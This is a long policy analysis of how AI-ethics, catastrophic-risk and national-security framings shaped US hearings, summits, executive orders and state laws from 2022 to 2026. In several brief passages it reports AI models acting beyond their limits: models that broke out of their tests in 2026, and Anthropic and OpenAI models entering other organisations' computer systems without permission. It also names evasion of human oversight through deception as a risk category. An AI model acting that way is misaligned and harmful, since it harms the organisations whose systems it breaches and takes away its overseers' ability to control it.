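After Republicans took control of both chambers, they chose the subjects and most of the witnesses. On 8 May 2025, all four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on winning the AI race were from companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data centre operator CoreWeave. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had asked senators two years earlier to license powerful models, told them that requiring government approval before release would damage the American lead.

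Two weeks later a House subcommittee discussed "AI regulation and the future of US leadership". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, probably the Democrats' choice, was the only ethics witness. The others were a business lobbyist, an investor and an analyst from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets. In June the House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken and Mark Beall. Beall is hard to classify because he had run AI policy at the Pentagon but now represented a group concerned about superintelligence. He counts here as a catastrophic-risk witness.

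In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help", where industry witnesses presented AI as an answer to labour shortages. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. However, members' own fears don't always match those of the witnesses. At another subcommittee meeting, Representative Dave Min warned colleagues that Congress could have "a revolution on our hands" if it failed to prepare, according to remarks published by his office.

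### From Bletchley to Delhi

An international summit differs from a hearing in that the host government sets the subject for everyone. Britain chose the safety of frontier models for its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the programme followed the catastrophic-risk researchers closely. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four categories of risk:

1. Misuse, mainly by people and groups outside governments, for example to make biological weapons.
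2. Unexpected abilities in new models.
3. Loss of control, or "rogue AI".
4. The effects of AI's spread through society, including bias, lost jobs and disinformation.

The ethics researchers' subjects were therefore on the agenda, but all in the last category. The strategists' main subject was largely missing. Britain had invited China, and the discussion of cyber attacks covered criminals and terrorists, whereas in Washington it would have covered Chinese spies. Even on loss of control, the delegates were calmer than the summit's critics had feared. They judged that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk.

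Most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit were not invited to it, and met at the British Library instead. Many accused the government of letting powerful companies define safety, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's public conversation with Musk at the end reinforced that impression. But Vice President Kamala Harris raised the ethics researchers' objection in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

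The subject broadened at each later meeting. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, took "people, planet and progress" as its themes.

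The hosts' interests probably explain much of this. France wanted investment, and India wanted a larger share of the technology for poorer countries. But the catastrophic-risk researchers kept some of what they had gained at Bletchley. The governments there had backed a scientific review of AI risks led by Bengio, and an edition came out shortly before each of the Paris and Delhi summits.

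## Which risk concepts entered executive action, and which were removed?

A president can use executive orders and memoranda to direct federal agencies on AI without a vote in Congress. Neither can create new law, so a president who wants to impose a duty on private companies must rely on a power Congress has already granted. The next president can cancel either one, also without a vote. Officials could therefore adopt the three groups' concepts quickly, and after January 2025 new officials could remove the ones they disliked.

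### The rights frame on its own

In October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It set out five principles:

1. Safe and effective systems.
2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination.
3. Data privacy.
4. Notice and explanation.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.

These are the AI ethics researchers' remedies almost item for item. The Blueprint also defined the researchers' central concept, algorithmic discrimination, as occurring when automated systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "impacts" covers disparate impact, so a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. The word "unjustified" does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because Northpointe thought its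 unequal error rates were justified and ProPublica did not.

Even "safe" belonged to the ethics frame in the Blueprint, where it described a system that people had tested for its intended use after consulting the communities it would affect. The Blueprint covered systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however simple the technology. A basic program that cut off disability benefits would therefore count. An advanced chemistry model might not, if nobody used it on the public.

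The Blueprint was explicitly non-binding. In February 2023, President Biden put nearly the same definition into Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which bound federal agencies.

### Three frames in one order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, after two of Schumer's nine forums and two days before the Bletchley summit. The order had eight guiding principles, ranging from safety to workers' rights, and included concerns from all three expert groups.

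Section 7 dealt with equity and civil rights. Biden gave the attorney general 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss how to prevent discrimination by automated systems, "including algorithmic discrimination". The attorney general also had to report on AI in criminal justice, where the COMPAS reporters had started, including sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. Other departments had to write guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors. The section assigned all of this work to agencies that already enforced civil rights law. It created no new duty for the companies that sell such systems.

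Section 4 dealt with safety and security, and it did create a duty for companies. It applied to a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, "or could be easily modified to" do so. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons;
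- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two examples reflect the misuse argument, including its emphasis on people who lack skill. The last reflects the loss-of-control argument, including the concern that a capable system will hide what it is doing. Biden's drafters left out the word "extinction" but adopted the mechanism behind the warning, which is better evidence of influence than the word would have been. The phrase about easy modification also follows the logic of *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, which called for rules for models that *could* have dangerous abilities.

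Until the Commerce Department settled on a technical test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if its training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower figure for biology shows that the drafters did not think danger depended on size alone. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them, and the threshold there was a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second. The two numbers fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at full speed, would need

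$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

to reach the model threshold, or about a month at 40 percent of full speed.

Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The catastrophic-risk researchers' main gain therefore depended on a power that Congress had granted for the kind of reasons strategists give. Using the Act was practical because Congress had passed no AI law, but it meant that federal policy treated a danger to everybody as a matter of national defence.

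Strategists got other measures they wanted besides the legal basis. Under the order, American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. Biden also told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to come to the United States, as the NSCAI had recommended, and commissioned a separate memorandum on AI and national security.

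The Commerce Department began collecting reports from developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### Rules for the government's own systems

The White House budget office, which can set binding rules for agencies, wrote the most detailed version of the ethics frame. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, created two categories of AI systems. "Safety-impacting" systems, such as software controlling a dam, could endanger people or infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" systems produced output that was a "principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services.

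Before using either kind, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. For a rights-impacting system, it also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, as defined in Order 14091. It had to consult affected groups, notify people the system had harmed, and offer them a human review. An agency that could not do all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

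This put the burden on the agency, as some researchers had wanted for years. The waiver was the weak point, because an agency's own chief AI officer could grant it. A second memorandum, M-24-18, extended similar expectations to agencies' contracts for buying AI.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25. It was mostly a strategists' document, about securing chip supplies, attracting talent and using AI in defence before rivals did. But it also made the new AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The memorandum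 separately assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the NSA, the signals intelligence agency.

A companion framework barred the military and intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Its list of risks included discrimination and bias. By the end of 2024, the same three frames appeared in the rules for civilian agencies, for defence and for the largest developers.

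### What Trump revoked and what he kept

President Trump revoked Orders 14110 and 14091 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report on large models had lasted less than fifteen months. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that he had "eliminated the Biden Administration's overreaching and harmful AI policies".

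Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). Its policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

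The only risk the order describes is a loss of leadership, which was the strategists' main fear. It identifies the previous administration's policies as the barriers, which makes it closer to Andreessen's manifesto than to the NSCAI, whose commissioners wanted a larger state role.

The budget office's replacement memoranda, issued on 3 April 2025, ten days late, kept more than the order's tone suggested. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", which still covers systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on people's rights or safety. Agencies still have to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a human review. The memorandum dropped the duty to look for algorithmic discrimination, along with the term itself. It also left notice off the list of minimum practices, which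 weakens the right to a review, since people who don't know that software was used in a decision have little reason to question it.

The procedures that AI ethics researchers had designed survived the change to a hostile government because agencies had already built offices and inventories around them. Their survival is the best support in the American record for Haas's expectation that expert influence would last once it became routine, although the concept that gave the procedures their purpose did not survive.

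### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Order 14179 had called for. The White House summary of a later directive, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy.

The Action Plan adopted the strategists' frame but included parts of the catastrophic-risk frame. It recommended that the government's testing centre evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control systems and robustness to attack. It also recommended that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers,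 an idea from Biden's revoked order. It recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which aims to prevent "woke AI" in the federal government. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI output. His examples included changing the race or sex of historical figures in generated images and building concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into models.

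The word "bias" stayed in federal policy, but its meaning changed. For Buolamwini and Gebru, a system was biased if it failed more often for some people than for others, which anyone could check by counting errors. Under the 2025 order, a system is biased if its answers lean toward a political view. That is much harder to measure, because two people can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about whether it leans. A developer's effort to correct unequal error rates could itself look ideological under this definition.

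Trump made that suspicion explicit in December 2025, in an order aimed at state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), builds on Order 14179. In it, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" and warned that such a ban might force AI models to produce false results. Chouldechova showed that a tool that equalises one kind of error between groups usually has to give up another kind of fairness. The complaint therefore has some basis, although neither choice makes the result simply false.

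### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. The White House complained that Biden's version had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on a single vendor. NSPM-11 directs agencies to quickly bring in advanced models from several companies, build high-security computing facilities, and set up a reserve of outside experts. It also orders an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

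Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure that their AI systems "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A catastrophic-risk researcher would choose the same words, but in NSPM-11 loss of control also includes a vendor switching the system off. When the military depends on a system, agencies must prevent any outside party, including the company that made it, from disabling or changing it without prior approval.

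These aims can conflict. A developer would want to withdraw a model at once after discovering a dangerous fault in it, while a military user mid-operation would want to keep it running. The requirement for prior approval gives the decision to the user.

The civil liberties language also narrowed. Biden's framework had listed discrimination among its risks. Trump's White House summary instead promised that agencies would never use AI to "embed ideological bias", for censorship or for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. The last promise covers only surveillance that is already illegal.

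### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

The American and British testing institutes both started in November 2023 with broad remits. The American AI Safety Institute was to test models for dangerous capabilities, and the White House also expected it to give guidance on watermarks, transparency, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The British institute's plans covered weapons, loss of control, and AI's effects on society, including biased outputs.

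Britain changed first, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry.

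Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change, and much of it didn't. The institute kept teams on alignment and on controlling AI systems, and that summer it launched an international fund for alignment research. In Britain, ethics researchers therefore lost their place in the institute, while little changed for catastrophic-risk researchers except the terminology.

The American change went further. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's research partners, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and adding a request to reduce ideological bias. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arguing that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

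Lutnick gave the centre these main tasks:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of their models;
- concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess foreign AI systems for security flaws and "malign foreign influence";
- guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments.

A centre that concentrated on "demonstrable" risks could set aside loss of control without anyone having to argue that it was unimportant. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws or helps with a chemical synthesis, but in June 2025 nobody could point to a model that had escaped its developer's control in the real world. The same criterion would now support including loss of control, since the models that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 demonstrated the risk.

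Evaluating the foreign systems on the list was a new task for the centre, and it suited the strategists. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than American models and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Action Plan had called for this kind of study.

The centre kept its predecessor's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. CAISI became CAISSI after the president changed the government's word for AI in September 2026. No change to its remit has been announced with this second renaming.

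### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had its own category for the most capable models. The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The signed version was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026).

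In Section 1, Trump credits American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI will "introduce new national security considerations". The dangers he describes come from outside, as threats to computer systems and adversaries who steal American technology.

**Section 2** is about defence. Most of it gives agencies 30 days to protect federal networks, extend security tools to places such as rural hospitals and community banks, and form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It presents AI as a defence as much as a threat, which fits the view that defenders can win if they patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The order supplies no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested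 funds for it.

Section 3(a) creates the designation "covered frontier model." Agencies had 60 days to design a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks, and to decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The director of the NSA designates models after consulting other officials.

A benchmark measures what a model can do, so unlike a compute threshold it can identify a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. But nobody can apply a benchmark until there is a model to test, and outsiders cannot examine a classified one. The arms controllers could publish their reasoning about missile defence and let opponents attack it, whereas an outside expert who thinks the NSA's threshold is too high cannot find out what it is.

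The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. A model that could teach a beginner to make a nerve agent, or one that deceived its developers, would fall outside the category unless it was also good at hacking.

Section 3(b) required officials to design "a voluntary framework" for designated models. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it early. The government would have access for "up to 30 days" before the developer's planned release to those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

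Thirty days is a short time to test a model for abilities its own developer may not have noticed, especially since agents keep improving when testers let them use more computation. But the thirty days come before even the trusted partners get the model, so the public release may be further off.

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. The government has not disclosed it, so the public does not know the terms on which companies share their models. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the arrangement would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short. All three are hard to check while the framework is undisclosed. The service also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

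In Section 3(c), the president expressly ruled out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Licensing had been the boldest proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Sam Altman had endorsed it before the Senate in 2023.

The clause limits only what "this section" authorises and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme would presumably consider that.

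Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This approach suits cases where a criminal uses a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to the incidents of July and August 2026, in which the models had gone beyond the limits their testers set and there was no obvious person to charge.

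The difference from Biden's category is easiest to see side by side.

| | Dual-use foundation model (October 2023) | Covered frontier model (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that count | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
| How a model qualifies | Interim threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for mainly biological data | Classified benchmark with an undisclosed threshold |
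| Who sets the test | Commerce Department | Several agencies; the NSA's director designates |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | May offer access for up to 30 days |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Position in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyber attacks. That is a fair summary, but it understates the continuity. The catastrophic-risk researchers' idea that the government should examine the strongest models before release survived, and Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, had already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA. The agencies in charge did change. NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute the developers' main contact, while Order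 14409 does not name the institute's successor and leaves the Commerce Department, through NIST, among the bodies that the security agencies and the Treasury consult.

### From artificial to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then polled his Truth Social followers on whether to use "super" or "superior", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". No expert community seems to have asked for the change.

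The executive order requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order defines SI as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing law. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

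This definition is so broad that a federal report would now call a tool like COMPAS Super Intelligence, because its predictions influence a real environment. Catastrophic-risk researchers such as Bostrom had used "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human abilities, which does not yet exist. Their best-known word has become standard federal usage without their meaning or their warning, which shows why borrowed vocabulary is poor evidence of influence.

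The same word was used for opposite policies about two weeks apart. A September 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop "Artificial Superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The phrase about modification is almost the same as the one in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. If Congress wrote Trump's definition into law, anyone who wanted to ban superintelligence would need another name for it.

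### The companies' accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
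2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone has fixed the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This is closer in content to the catastrophic-risk researchers' programme than Order 14409 is. It covers biological and chemical dangers, it uses the word "alignment", and its clause on hacking concerns what a model does without instructions. That clause came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own. None of the four layers concerns discrimination.

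The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord mentions that laws or regulations might make sense eventually but sets no date, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

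An outside auditor is the most useful part, because Navaie's sample of alignment papers suggested that outside checks were rare in the field. But an auditor's report that goes only to the board will not help an official or a rival researcher, and companies that set their own standards can lower them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. At least in that case, the company lacked someone with the authority to make the executives listen, and a board committee may or may not provide that.

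### The missing definition

Order 14434 also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose wording for a legal definition of super intelligence. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that Kratsios's proposal should also cover possible changes to the statutory definition of AI and further executive action. Wiley's lawyers expected the proposal to be in line with a speech Kratsios had given at the UN Security Council, in which he praised the technology's opportunities and warned governments against building new international institutions to govern it.

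If Kratsios renames the existing definition, only the name changes. If he proposes a narrower one, limited to very capable systems, laws that now cover ordinary decision software could stop covering it, depending on how Congress amended them. The ethics researchers would have the most to lose from a narrower definition, because the systems they study are often not very capable.

The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and no proposal appears to have been publicly reported by 6 December. That day, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) described a government using both terms. The State Department called its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term whatever the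 federal government called it, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep it except when referring to models at or near superintelligence.

Trump himself came close to the older meaning that week. On 4 December he said he preferred "super" because it was more accurate, but conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and would need some care.

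## Which risk concepts entered legislation?

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order because repealing it takes another vote. Legislators also have to define the risk carefully, since courts may apply the definition to cases nobody foresaw. Colorado, California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that define AI risk, and a system that one law treats as a serious risk may not be covered by another.

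Two hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an employer buys software that ranks qualified women below male job applicants who are no better qualified. In the second, a chatbot gives an amateur step-by-step help with growing and spreading a pathogen.

### Colorado's duty of care

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law built on the ethics frame. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination much as the White House's 2022 Blueprint had, but replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful". That change made existing discrimination law the test of what counts as unfair. The law covered unintentional discrimination too, as The Colorado Sun (2024) pointed out when the governor signed the bill.

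The law covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The hiring tool is the standard case. Its maker would have had to:

- take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination;
- give the employer documents on the training data and on how it had tested for bias;
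- tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the tool had probably discriminated.

The law also required the employer to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. Applicants would have learned about the software before the decision, and rejected applicants could have demanded the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed. AI ethics researchers had recommended these remedies for years, and unlike the Blueprint or Biden's 2023 order, the law imposed them on private companies.

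The law would not have covered the pathogen chatbot, however many people it might help to kill, because the chatbot makes no decisions about anyone's job or home. The law also exempted chatbots that only inform people, provided that their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

### The lawsuit and the rewrite

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law "with reservations" and asked industry to help fine-tune it before its planned start on 1 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

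On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. It brought six constitutional claims, the most prominent of which concerned free speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the statute "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law" and accused the state of trying to build its own views into AI systems. That argument fits a chatbot's answers about politics better than a score on a job application, and the law would have applied to xAI's chatbot, Grok, mainly when somebody used it to help make decisions such as hiring.

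The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. In the announcement, one official condemned "woke DEI ideology" and another warned about the "AI race", so the government attacked the ethics researchers' concept partly with the strategists' argument.

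The point about diversity has some basis in the text, but it was overstated. The department described a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms", but the clause covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. An employer could have used the exemption to advertise a job more widely, but it is doubtful that the exemption also protected an employer who then favoured some of those applicants.

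No court decided the question that spring. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because legislators might replace the law before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that a magistrate judge granted the request. xAI would have 28 days to renew its challenge after the state adopted new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

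Senators introduced a replacement for the 2024 law on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Its lead sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. He may have thought the new version was better, or preferred a weaker law to one that a federal court might strike down.

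*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Washington privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the amended law no longer requires a duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments or reports to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and instead regulates technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

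The hiring tool is still covered. The employer must notify applicants and, within 30 days of rejecting one, explain what part the software played. A rejected applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to overrule the software and "does not default to the system output", but the employer must provide this only to the extent "commercially reasonable". The applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the score.

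A woman applying for a job can find out that software ranked her, but not whether it ranks women lower. Finding that out would require comparing many applicants, which the employer no longer has to do. Federal officials had made a similar cut to the government's own AI rules in 2025.

The replacement law does help her if she sues under older discrimination laws. A court would divide the fault between the employer and the software's maker according to what each did, and neither could use a contract to push the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law itself. Until 2030, he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time position.

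In late 2026 Colorado was still writing the rules to implement its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The state published a draft in August and took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw (2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligations. The state had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other advocacy groups wanted stronger rules.

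Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and its replacement was on course to start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's challenge might still delay the replacement (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), but EPIC thought the rewrite might have left xAI with nothing to challenge.

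California will start enforcing its privacy law's rules on automated decisions on the same day. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's because they apply only to software that substantially replaces human judgement. But they give people more control, since a business must let them opt out or appeal to someone who can change the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability and work "without unlawfully discriminating". This gives employers who want to use the exception a good reason to check whether their tools reject qualified women, which keeps a little of the ethics researchers' idea in the rules.

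### California's second attempt

California's best-known AI laws come from the catastrophic-risk researchers' side. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. The bill applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its central term, "critical harm", covered mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be criminal if a person did them.

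A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 after criticism from Anthropic and others. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress still opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

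Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The second objection resembles one an AI ethics researcher might make, but the veto did not write that concern into law. Newsom had also heard from the technology industry, which is very important to California.

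After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener wrote those ideas into SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The three bills define the danger in similar ways but set different numbers:

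| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Model | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million, or a cheaper model trained to imitate one |
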